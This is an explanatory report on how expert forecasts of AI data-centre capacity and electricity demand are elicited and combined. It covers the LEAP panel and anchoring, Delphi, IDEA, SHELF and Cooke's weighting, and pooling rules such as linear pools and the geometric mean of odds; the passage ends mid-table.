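Forecasters can agree on a number while disagreeing about what would happen under particular conditions. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median forecast for annual US economic growth was 2.5% in every group. The economists' forecasts were fairly close together, but the range of plausible outcomes widened when they were asked to assume rapid AI progress. The same may be true of forecasts of data-centre capacity. In Wave 4 of LEAP, some panellists explained the rapid construction of data centres as a bubble,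 while others expected AI agents to greatly increase companies' revenue. The two groups could give similar medians for 2030 and still disagree about what would happen if investors lost confidence.

Short summaries tend to lose this information. Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list from which LEAP recruits superforecasters, argued in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the blog post on LEAP's Wave 5 left out nuance contained in the full report.

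### Anchoring and the panel's independence

People who see a number before they make an estimate tend to stay close to it. Psychologists call this anchoring. LEAP accepts some risk of it because panellists have limited time and need to understand what they are forecasting. The electricity question came with several figures:

| Source given to panellists | What it covers | Share of US electricity |
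|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI, 2024 | 1.0% |
| Berkeley's 2024 report | All data centres, 2028 | 6.7–12% |
| National Academy of Sciences | All data centres, 2030 | 4.6–9.1% |
| Epoch AI | AI, 2030 | about 10% |

The background text also linked to the IEA's chapter on energy demand from AI.

The panel's median of 7% is for AI alone and the ranges in the table are for all data centres, so the median does not show agreement with them even though it falls inside both. If AI servers use 55% of data-centre electricity in 2030, as Berkeley now expects, 7% for AI implies almost 13% for all data centres. That is higher than the top of either range, although Berkeley's was for 2028. The median panellist may have thought the two forecasts were too low and moved towards Epoch AI's 10%, or some panellists may have read the figures for all data centres as figures for AI.

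LEAP reports that many forecasters anchored on institutional projections in their written explanations. One expert cited forecasts of 7.5% by 2030 from the Boston Consulting Group and 8.6% by 2035 from Bloomberg. The expert noticed that both covered all data centres, not only AI, and estimated AI's current share of data-centre electricity at about 28%.

Because the panel relied on institutional forecasts, its numbers can also go out of date when the institutions revise theirs. In February 2026, five months after Wave 2 closed, EPRI's *Data Centers Could Consume Up to 17% of U.S. Electricity by 2030* (2026) put data-centre load 60% above EPRI's 2024 estimates.

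Wave 4 raises the same problem more directly. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the experts' 92 GW "aligns with" the IEA's projections of 62 to 108 GW for 2030. But the question's definition and the 36 GW baseline for 2024 both come from the IEA. LEAP normally gives panellists a baseline where one exists, so they probably saw the 36 GW figure. The institute's summary doesn't indicate whether they also saw the 2030 projections, though anyone who looked up the source of the definition could have found them.

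Two forecasts that share a baseline can agree even when both are wrong. Suppose that the true capacity in 2024 was 45 GW, 25% more than the IEA's estimate. A panellist who multiplied 36 GW by 2.6 would have forecast about 115 GW from the correct baseline. If the IEA's projections also scale with its baseline, they should have been about 78 to 135 GW. Both forecasts would be too low by the same proportion, and the panellist's 92 GW would still fall inside the published range.

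The range is also wide enough to make a match likely. Any forecast of growth between 9.5% and 20% a year from 36 GW would fall inside it, and the median forecasts of superforecasters and the public both did. The IEA also doesn't usually attach probabilities to its ranges. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Pose Challenge to Global Power Industry* describes a more recent set of IEA projections, with four scenarios for world data-centre electricity use in 2030, from 833 to 1,008 TWh.

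The match still suggests that informed people found the IEA's range believable, because panellists had a financial reason to be accurate and were free to reject the IEA's numbers. If most of them had thought the IEA badly wrong, their median could have been 50 or 200 GW. But the match isn't a second measurement of how much capacity exists or is on the way.

Murphy and colleagues found that the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy specialists rarely gave significantly different forecasts. This similarity needs the same caution, because all the groups received the same background text. It would be stronger evidence if each group had worked from its own information.

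The institute could measure how much anchoring matters by giving a random half of the panellists only the definition and the other half the published forecasts as well. If the two groups' medians were close, the published numbers would have had little influence. It would also help to ask panellists for an estimate before and after they see the forecasts, much as some structured methods collect answers in several rounds.

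### A question that LEAP misreported

The wording of a question can also change what an answer means. LEAP's survey asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of what had happened. The average expert's answer of 23% was a forecast of a vote share, but the first version of LEAP's report presented it as the chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030.

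The critic Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem, and the blogger titotal explained it in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. For example, a panellist might give rapid progress a 20% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share choosing "rapid" is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. If she expects 30% of the panel to choose "rapid" wrongly, her answer rises to 42%, although her view of AI progress is the same.

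Some panellists seem to have been confused too. At least one superforecaster admitted that he had answered the wrong question, so correcting the report can't fully repair the data. The institute changed the wording in several places but defended the format, saying that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives it something to score. It also argued that its main findings did not depend on this question, and titotal agreed that the error did not invalidate the rest of the report. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) also objected that even the "slow" scenario described very fast progress, so panellists who expected less had no suitable option.

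titotal considered the electricity question clear and unproblematic. It also has an advantage that the question on AI progress lacks, because the institute plans to score it against outside data on electricity use. Scoring people on what the panel will later believe rewards them for predicting their colleagues' opinions, and they can do that well even if the colleagues are wrong.

### Open forecasting platforms

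Anyone can register and forecast on open platforms such as Good Judgment Open. Its question *As of 18 December 2026, how powerful will the largest announced frontier* (2025) covers the largest AI data centre that any company has announced for construction in the United States by the end of 2030. The question opened on 19 December 2025, closes on 18 December 2026, and has six possible answers, from less than 3,000 MW to 6,000 MW or more. When it opened, the largest plan was Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, at 3,328 MW by 2027. The page then gave each answer a probability of 16.67%, but this was an even split set before forecasts came in and doesn't reflect the crowd's opinion.

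The question is about announcements, which can be far ahead of construction. The largest AI data centre in operation is xAI's Colossus 2, with an estimated 950 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier data center power*. The power of the largest operating site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, an operating site would take about another 18 months to reach 3,328 MW, and longer if that figure includes cooling and other overheads.

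Good Judgment Open will settle the question with Epoch AI's data, which participants can look up at any time. This makes scoring simple, but a forecaster who follows Epoch AI closely could score well even if Epoch AI's estimates were wrong. The platform also shows the crowd's current forecast next to the question. Later participants can learn from it or copy it, so a thousand forecasts may contain far fewer than a thousand independent judgements.

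### Experts have underestimated AI benchmarks

LEAP's forecasts of infrastructure for 2030 can't be scored yet, but some of its forecasts of AI performance have already turned out too low. In Wave 4, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% before the institute had published the Wave 4 results. However, a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five.

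In Wave 8, panellists forecast the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the research organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. AI had therefore made most of the progress that the panellists expected by the end of the year, with more than seven months left.

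Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored 169 people's forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions. The institute found that both groups had underestimated progress on three older benchmarks. Their past accuracy is therefore no reason to prefer either the superforecasters' forecast of 86 GW or the experts' 92 GW.

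The two numbers are not necessarily too low. Capacity in 2030 depends on chip factories, power connections and buildings that take years to complete, and forecasters can know about some of these in advance. A benchmark score, by contrast, can jump when one company releases one model.

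## How do Delphi and other structured methods collect expert judgements, and do they help?

LEAP's panellists see published figures before they answer and give one forecast per wave. In structured elicitation, experts usually write down their own estimates first, then find out what the others think and why, and revise. Experiments suggest that revising tends to make estimates a little more accurate, partly because experts find out when they have misread a question. But it also makes answers more alike, even when they are no more accurate.

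### A Delphi exercise, step by step

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed Delphi, the best-known of these methods, at RAND in the early 1950s. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early test that had been kept secret for about ten years. Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output by a set amount. The experts answered five questionnaires at roughly weekly intervals. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs and their last from 167 to 360, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. The answers converged, but nobody could check the true number, so the test could not show whether they became more accurate.

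Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, sets out a version with four rounds:

| Round | What the experts receive | What they send back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question | An estimate, and a rating of their own competence from 1 (highest) to 4 |
| 2 | The median and the middle half of the answers | A revised estimate, with reasons |
| 3 | The new median and middle half, and a summary of the reasons for high and low answers | Criticism of the reasons they find unconvincing |
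| 4 | The latest median and middle half, and a summary of the counter-arguments | A final estimate |

The group's answer is the median of the final estimates. In Brown's example, experts forecast the world's population in 2000. Those with low estimates expected birth control to spread quickly, while those with high estimates expected medicine to reduce death rates. If the question were about data-centre capacity, the experts' reasons might show that only the high estimates include cryptocurrency mining. The organiser could then clarify the question before the next round.

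*Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) explains why the experts answer separately. Studies of committees had found that the person who talks most has a large influence on the group's opinion, even if others know more about the problem. Anonymous answers reduce this influence, and written summaries filter out irrelevant talk. Dalkey considered it normal for the experts to still disagree in the last round.

An organiser also needs a rule for when to stop. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 studies and found that 30% stopped after a fixed number of rounds, 23% when the experts reached consensus and 9% when answers became stable. In 46% the rule was unclear or missing. Stopping as soon as a consensus appears can exaggerate agreement, because answers shift a little between rounds and the organiser may stop at a round when they happen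 to be close together. Waiting for stable answers avoids this, and lets a study end even if the experts still disagree.

Experts who drop out can also create a false consensus. Suppose 14 of 20 experts (70%) accept a forecast. If four of the six dissenters leave before the next round, agreement rises to 14 of 16 (88%), although nobody has changed their mind. Schifano and Niederberger found that, in the studies whose panels did not grow, the last round had on average 19% fewer experts than the first.

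### Letting experts talk: IDEA and SHELF

Two other methods let experts discuss the question, but only after each has made a private estimate. The first is the IDEA protocol, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". In the version that Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested, each expert gives a lower bound, an upper bound, a best estimate and a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies between the bounds. The organiser then stretches or shrinks each range so that all of them represent 80% confidence:

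standardised lower bound = best estimate − (best estimate − lower bound) × 80 ÷ stated confidence

For example, an expert might forecast 110 GW of data-centre capacity and be 60% confident that the true figure is between 90 and 150 GW. Rescaling the range to 80% confidence moves the lower bound to 110 − 20 × 80 ÷ 60, or about 83 GW, and the upper bound to 110 + 40 × 80 ÷ 60, or about 163 GW.

The experts see each other's ranges without names and discuss them with a facilitator. They compare evidence and check that they understand the question the same way. Each then gives a second private estimate, and the organiser averages these to get the group's answer. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* points out that the experts therefore don't have to agree.

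The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) also starts with private judgements and a discussion, but the group then has to agree on a single probability distribution, a process that Gosling (2018), in *SHELF*, calls behavioural aggregation. The experts try to describe what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the discussion (O'Hagan, 2023, *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF*). They don't have to adopt the distribution as their own opinion.

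IDEA and SHELF can give very different results. Ana, Ben and Chloe, the invented forecasters from earlier, expected US data centres to use 400, 600 and 1,100 TWh in 2030. If discussion changed nobody's mind, the IDEA average would be 700 TWh. Averaging the ends of their 80% ranges would give a range of 617 to 783 TWh, which contains none of their three best estimates. In SHELF, they might decide that an observer who had heard all three arguments would be very unsure, and agree on a range from 400 to 1,100 TWh. That range would reflect their disagreement better, but the method depends on a facilitator who can stop one confident person from deciding the answer.

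### When does a Delphi study have a consensus?

Dalkey and Helmer devised Delphi to obtain a reliable consensus of expert opinion, but Dalkey used the median as the group's answer and did not aim for unanimity. Many later studies declare a consensus only if a set percentage of the experts agree. Schifano and Niederberger found this kind of definition in 81% of the studies they reviewed. For example, a study might require 75% of the panel to choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. The most common thresholds were 70% (87 studies), 80% (67 studies) and 75% (49 studies), but they ranged from 40% to 100%. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* cites one earlier review that found thresholds as low as 20% and another that found 11 statistical definitions of consensus.

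Other studies use the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the answers. They commonly count a range of 1 or less on a five-point scale as consensus. *Q sample construction* found that several reports based this rule on two older studies that had used the interquartile deviation, which is half the interquartile range. The original limit therefore allowed a spread twice as wide, and neither of the older studies reported using a five-point scale.

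For a forecast in gigawatts, the organiser also has to decide how close two numbers must be to count as agreement. Suppose ten experts forecast 85, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115, 120, 130, 150 and 190 GW. The median is 112.5 GW.

| Distance from the median that counts as agreement | Experts who agree |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4 of 10 |
| 20% | 7 of 10 |
| 25% | 8 of 10 |

With a threshold of 70%, the forecasts meet the definition of consensus if they can differ from the median by up to 20%, but not if they can differ by only 10%. The middle half of the answers runs from 100 to 130 GW, which an organiser could describe as either narrow or wide. Anyone who chooses the rule after seeing the answers can usually find one that gives the result they prefer, so the organiser should publish the distance and the threshold before the first round. Only 36% of the studies in Schifano and Niederberger's review reported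 defining consensus in advance, and 61% did not report when they defined it.

### Does feedback make answers more accurate?

In 1964, RAND asked its staff twenty questions whose answers could be looked up in an almanac. One group of 23 people saw a summary of the group's answers before revising their own, while a control group of 11 reconsidered theirs without one. According to Brown, the group that saw the summary agreed more closely, but the control group's second answers were just as accurate. Much of the benefit of a second round may therefore come from reconsidering the question, which a forecaster can do alone.

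Larger experiments were more favourable to Delphi. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes ten experiments in which 14 groups of students gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions. Anonymous feedback improved the group's estimate more often than not, while face-to-face discussion more often made it worse. These questions were also about known facts, and forecasting may be different. Brown reports one experiment with real forecasts, in which Robert Campbell randomly divided students in two business seminars into Delphi groups and groups that could talk freely. The Delphi groups predicted 16 economic series for the first quarter of 1966 more accurately.

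None of these experiments tested forecasts several years ahead. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974) concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and lacked scientific validation. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) followed up with the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast and found that their predictions had been too optimistic. One poor forecast is weak evidence about the method in general, but it does show that several rounds of feedback may not remove a bias that most of the panel shares.

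Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA by asking 76 people to predict 14 future measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the number of starfish. They were later able to score 13 of these. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best estimate in the second round, 36 became more accurate. Six of the eight groups also improved, but only slightly. The groups' 80% ranges contained the true answer 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards.

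Some of the largest improvements came from correcting misunderstandings. One participant had estimated a starfish density of 60, realised the mistake during the discussion and changed the answer to 0.6. The true value was 0.14. But the study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the discussion and how much from thinking again.

Seeing other people's answers can also do harm. In an experiment that Jan Lorenz and colleagues published in 2011, people answered factual questions several times, and some could see what others had answered. This narrowed the spread of answers without making the group more accurate. An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose that the true capacity is 100 GW:

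| | Individual estimates (GW) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 95, 105, 130, 150, 220 | 140 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the mean | 117.5, 122.5, 135, 145, 180 | 140 |
| Only the three least accurate people move halfway | 95, 105, 135, 145, 180 | 132 |

In the second row, the spread has halved, but the mean is as far from the true value as before. The range of answers no longer includes the true value, so a planner who treated the spread as a measure of uncertainty would be worse off.

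The third row shows how feedback can help. In 2017, Joshua Becker and colleagues argued in reply to Lorenz that the effect of social influence depends on who can see whose answers. When everyone in a network had equal influence, the group's average became more accurate, because people who started close to the truth revised their answers less. When one person was at the centre of the network, the others moved towards that person's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Dalkey's experiments from 1968 fit the first result, because how much people changed their answers depended on their distance from the true answer as well as from the group's median.

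A Delphi panel has no central member, because everyone receives the same summary. But for data-centre forecasts, a prominent published figure such as the IEA's could influence the panel as a central member would.

### Weighting experts with test questions: Cooke's classical model

Brown's experts rated their own competence, but Hemming and colleagues found that neither self-ratings nor years of experience predicted accuracy. Roger Cooke's classical model measures performance directly. As *Expert Elicitation* explains, experts answer the questions of interest along with test questions from their field whose answers the organiser knows. Experts who do better on the test questions get more weight.

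For every question, each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which the expert has assigned probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The table shows where the true answers to ten test questions fell for two invented experts:

| Interval | Expected | Dan | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 5th to 50th | 4.5 | 2 | 4 |
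| 50th to 95th | 4.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |

Dan is badly overconfident. Six of the ten answers fell outside his 90% ranges, when only one should have. The model measures the mismatch like this:

statistic = 2 × number of questions × sum over intervals of s × ln(s ÷ p)

Here s is the share of true answers that fell in an interval and p is the share expected. For Dan:

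2 × 10 × (2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.45)) = 20 × (1.075 − 0.324) ≈ 15.0

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by chance. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* describes it as a p-value. The organiser calculates the score from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Dan's score is about 0.002. Eva's statistic is 0.89, which gives a score of about 0.83.

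Ten questions are too few to detect ranges that are too wide. An expert with five answers in each of the two middle intervals, and none outside, would still score 0.55. The model therefore also has an information score, which rewards narrow distributions. It compares each expert's distribution with a flat one across a background range wide enough to cover all the experts' answers:

information = sum over intervals of p × ln(p ÷ r)

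In this formula, r is the share of the background range that the interval covers. Suppose that the background range is 50 to 250 GW. Dan's percentiles are 90, 110 and 130 GW, so his four intervals cover 20%, 10%, 10% and 60% of it:

0.05 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.2) + 2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45 ÷ 0.1) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 1.16

Eva's percentiles are 70, 110 and 190 GW, which give a score of 0.29. The model averages these scores over all the questions. If both experts' averages happened to match this example, their weights would be:

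| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 0.002 | 1.16 | 0.002 | 1% |
| Eva | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 99% |

Dan's distribution is four times as informative as Eva's, but this hardly helps him because calibration scores vary much more than information scores. The organiser can also set a minimum calibration score. With a minimum of 0.05, Dan would get no weight. The final forecast is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

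*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies. Performance weights did better in 32 of them, but this comparison used the same test questions to set the weights and to judge the result. A fairer test in the paper used some of the questions to set the weights and the rest to score the forecasts. With 80% of the questions used to set the weights, the performance-weighted forecasts had 75% of the equal-weight forecasts' calibration score but were twice as informative. Performance weighting therefore gives narrower but somewhat less reliable ranges. A utility that mainly wants to avoid surprises might reasonably prefer equal weights.

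### What an elicitation on AI infrastructure could ask

Nobody seems to have published a Delphi study or other formal expert elicitation on AI compute, data-centre capacity or data centres' electricity use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI in areas such as health care, manufacturing and general AI capabilities. Researchers have also used expert elicitation to estimate the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026). Some of that work used panels of experts simulated by language models. Such panels would be cheap to run on data-centre questions too, but experts simulated by the same model share its training data, so their agreement would be weak evidence that their forecasts are right.

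An organiser could start by splitting the forecast into parts. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) lists the main uncertainties for electricity planners, including which projects are real, when they will connect to the grid and how quickly their demand will grow. Server utilisation belongs on the list too, since it was part of the change that moved Berkeley's forecast most. Each question could have a matching test question:

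| Question about the future | Test question |
|---|---|
| What share of US capacity now under construction will be running by the end of 2028? | Of the capacity that a grid operator expected to connect in 2025, what share was running at the end of that year? |
| How much computing power will the AI chips sold in 2028 have, in H100-equivalents? | What was the figure for a recent quarter? |
| How busy will the servers that answer users' requests be in 2030? | How busy were they last month at a data centre whose operator has shared its records? |
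| What will Microsoft's capex be in 2028? | What will Microsoft report for next quarter? |

The capex question has the most reliable answer, because it comes from company accounts. Chip sales make a weaker test, because the figure used as the correct answer is an analysts' estimate. Experts may also remember published figures for past years, so questions about data due in the next few months are better, where they exist. But someone who is good at predicting the next quarter may not be good at predicting 2030.

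The panel could be small. In the reef study, groups of five to nine people were about as accurate as all 58 second-round participants combined. About a quarter of participants dropped out, so Hemming and colleagues recommend recruiting 10 to 12 people per group. With 36 experts, an organiser could run three separate groups, each mixing grid planners, chip analysts, builders and data-centre operators.

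Participants should give a first estimate before the organiser hands out any published forecasts, and should list the data they used. The organiser could then check whether groups that reached similar answers had used different data.

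## How should several estimates be combined into one?

Surveys and most Delphi exercises produce several separate estimates, and someone has to choose a formula to combine them into one forecast. The choice can change the answer a lot. In the example below, one common formula gives a 4% chance that US data centres will use more than 1,000 TWh in 2030, while another gives 18% from the same expert forecasts. Which formula is right depends mostly on where the experts got their evidence.

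Suppose that three invented experts forecast this electricity use. Each gives a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Each curve has a standard deviation of 0.25 on the log scale, so each expert's 80% range runs from 27% below the median to 38% above it:

| Expert | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Fay | 400 TWh | 290–551 |
| Gil | 650 TWh | 472–895 |
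| Hana | 1,000 TWh | 726–1,378 |

### Averaging single numbers

An organiser who has only the three medians can take their mean (683 TWh), their median (650 TWh) or their geometric mean (638 TWh). The geometric mean is the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the same result:

exp((ln 400 + ln 650 + ln 1,000) ÷ 3) = 638

A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest, so it needs a larger group. The table uses the ten forecasts from the Delphi example, which ran from 85 to 190 GW, and shows what happens if someone types the highest one as 1,900:

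| Rule | Correct data | With the typing error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 120 GW | 291 GW |
| Geometric mean | 117 GW | 147 GW |
| Trimmed mean | 116 GW | 116 GW |
| Median | 112.5 GW | 112.5 GW |

The median and the trimmed mean protect against mistakes. They would also ignore a forecaster who had a good reason for an unusual number.

When a quantity grows by multiples, forecasters often average the logarithms of the estimates, which gives the geometric mean. If one person expects AI compute to double and another expects it to grow eightfold, the arithmetic mean is fivefold growth. The geometric mean is fourfold, or two doublings, which is halfway between one doubling and three. The geometric mean also gives the same answer when a ratio is inverted. If two forecasts of chip efficiency are 2 and 8 operations per unit of energy, their arithmetic mean is 5. Written as energy per operation, the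 same forecasts are 0.5 and 0.125, and their arithmetic mean corresponds to an efficiency of only 3.2. The geometric mean corresponds to an efficiency of 4 in both cases.

The ordinary mean is still useful for budgets. A company that pays for each TWh needs the expected total, and high outcomes add to that total in proportion to their size.

### Combining whole distributions

The experts' medians don't show how unsure they are, so it is better to combine their full distributions. The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities:

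pooled density = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + w₃ × f₃

Here f₁ is the height of the first expert's probability curve at a given value, and the weights add up to one. The example uses equal weights, but an organiser could use performance weights like Cooke's. The logarithmic pool multiplies the curves instead:

pooled density = c × f₁^w₁ × f₂^w₂ × f₃^w₃

The constant c rescales the result so that the total probability is one.

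Quantile averaging takes the mean of the experts' values at each percentile. Their 90th percentiles are 551, 895 and 1,378 TWh, so the pooled 90th percentile is 941 TWh. An organiser can instead take the geometric mean at each percentile, which is the same as averaging the quantiles on a log scale.

| Rule | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Log standard deviation | Chance of more than 1,000 TWh |
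|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 349 | 645 | 1,150 | 0.45 | 18% |
| Logarithmic pool | 463 | 638 | 879 | 0.25 | 4% |
| Quantile averaging in logs | 463 | 638 | 879 | 0.25 | 4% |
| Quantile averaging in TWh | 496 | 683 | 941 | 0.25 | 6% |

The linear pool is wider because it includes the disagreement between the experts. On the log scale, the variance within each forecast is 0.25², or 0.063, and the variance between the three medians is 0.140. These add up to 0.203, so the pool's standard deviation is 0.45.

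Quantile averaging leaves out this disagreement. *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) explains that it averages the experts' central values and their spreads separately. If Hana had forecast 2,000 TWh instead of 1,000, averaging in logs would raise the pooled median to 804 TWh, but the log standard deviation would still be 0.25. The logarithmic pool is narrow because it multiplies the experts' probability densities, so one expert can nearly rule out a value that others consider plausible, as Fay does by treating 1,000 TWh as almost impossible.

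The logarithmic pool and log-quantile averaging match here only because the three experts are equally confident. Suppose instead there were two experts, one with a median of 400 TWh and a log standard deviation of 0.1, and the other with a median of 1,000 TWh and a log standard deviation of 0.4. Log-quantile averaging would give a median of 632 TWh. The logarithmic pool would give 422 TWh, because the narrow curve dominates the product. This is useful if the first expert knows more, but harmful if she is overconfident.

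The linear pool and quantile averaging in TWh always have the same mean, as the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes. In the example, that mean is 705 TWh, which is higher than the 683 TWh from averaging the medians because a lognormal distribution has a long upper tail. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) mention pooling the probabilities and then calculating the expected value as an indirect way to combine estimates of a quantity.

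LEAP instead takes the panel's median for each percentile. Gil's percentiles are always in the middle, so the result would be Gil's forecast, unchanged. Fay's and Hana's forecasts would matter only because they lie on either side of his. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proposes a closely related rule and shows that it is better calibrated than the linear pool when the experts are independent and well calibrated, which is a demanding condition for forecasts of data centres.

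### Which pool suits a planner who must allow for extremes?

A planner who has to cope with very high demand should usually start with the linear pool. At the 90th percentile, the linear pool gives 1,150 TWh and the logarithmic pool gives 879 TWh, a difference of about 31 GW of continuous demand.

The distance between the experts' medians also suggests that the narrower pools understate the uncertainty. If all three experts were well calibrated and made independent errors, their medians would be this far apart only about 3% of the time, and even less often if their errors tended to go in the same direction. At least one expert's range is therefore probably too narrow, and only the linear pool allows for this.

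However, the linear pool can be too wide. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, call this a common objection and report that comparisons with quantile averaging have had mixed results. They propose a rule that lies between the two. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013) compared the linear pool with quantile averaging on forecasts of US growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Quantile averaging did better, even when the linear pool was already overconfident.

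Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, found the opposite problem in 49 expert elicitations. For each rule, he tested whether the true answers fell within the pooled percentiles as often as they should:

| Rule | Studies that failed at the 5% level | Studies that failed at the 0.1% level |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile averaging | 28 | 15 |
| Linear pool with performance weights | 3 | 1 |
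| Linear pool with equal weights | 2 | 1 |

Even a perfectly calibrated rule would fail about 2 of 49 tests at the 5% level by chance, so the equal-weight linear pool did about as well as could be expected. Data-centre forecasts for 2030 seem closer to Cooke's studies than to the economic survey, because nobody has had much practice at forecasting an AI boom several years ahead, while economists forecast growth and inflation every quarter and soon see the results.

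### Yes-or-no questions

Some questions have only two answers, such as whether a 5 GW data centre will be running by the end of 2028. Suppose that three experts give probabilities of 1%, 10% and 40%. The mean is 17% and the median is 10%. A popular alternative is the geometric mean of odds, where the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds: 0.01 ÷ 0.99 = 0.010, 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.111, 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.667

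geometric mean = cube root of (0.010 × 0.111 × 0.667) = 0.091

pooled probability = 0.091 ÷ 1.091 = 8.3%

This is the logarithmic pool for a question with two answers. It is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds, or log-odds.

Defenders of the geometric mean of odds like that it responds to extreme probabilities. If the first expert says 0.01% instead of 1%, perhaps because she knows that no developer has ordered enough transformers, the geometric mean of odds falls from 8.3% to 1.9%, while the mean of the probabilities only falls from 17% to 16.7%. But this sensitivity is a weakness if the expert is careless, because one absurdly low number can outweigh everyone else's estimates.

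*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a blog post, argues for the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. In one example, exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives every outcome 32.5%, so the total is only 97.5%. Some commenters replied that the organiser can rescale the numbers to total 100%. The author objected that the probability of the first outcome would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

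The two sides also make different assumptions about the experts. In the post's example, one expert has all the useful information but nobody knows which one, so averaging the probabilities is correct. A commenter simulated experts who had watched the same events but stopped at different times. Those who watched longer knew more and tended to give more extreme probabilities, so averaging log-odds worked better.

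The mean has a guarantee that the geometric mean of odds lacks. It involves the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which combines five runs of an AI forecaster, proves that the mean probability never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average. The 5 GW example shows the difference:

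| Forecast | Score if the site is running | Score if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the three experts | 0.717 | 0.057 |
| Mean of probabilities (17%) | 0.689 | 0.029 |
| Geometric mean of odds (8.3%) | 0.840 | 0.007 |

The geometric mean of odds does worse than the average expert if the site is running, and much better than the mean if it isn't. It has the better expected score if the true probability is below about 12.7%. The AI forecasting paper still averages log-odds on one of its benchmarks, and describes this choice as empirical.

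Results from Metaculus, an open forecasting platform, also favour the geometric mean of odds, but only slightly. On 899 resolved questions, with more weight on recent forecasts, the Brier score was 0.116 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean of probabilities. Without this weighting, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.130 and the mean of probabilities 0.138. Giving recent forecasts more weight therefore mattered more than the choice of formula. The geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default for a large group of careful forecasters. With three forecasters, one of whom may be unreliable, the median or the mean of probabilities is safer.

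### Extremizing

All the averages so far lie between the lowest and highest forecast, but the best estimate can lie outside that range if the experts know different things. Suppose that 5% of comparable projects have opened on time, and that three experts each start from this figure. One then looks at power supply, one at chip orders and one at construction, and each finds evidence that raises their probability to 10%. Someone who had seen all three pieces of evidence should give a probability above 10%.

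Extremizing corrects for this by moving the average further away from the starting estimate:

pooled log-odds = starting log-odds + d × (average log-odds − starting log-odds)

| How much the experts' evidence overlaps | d | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
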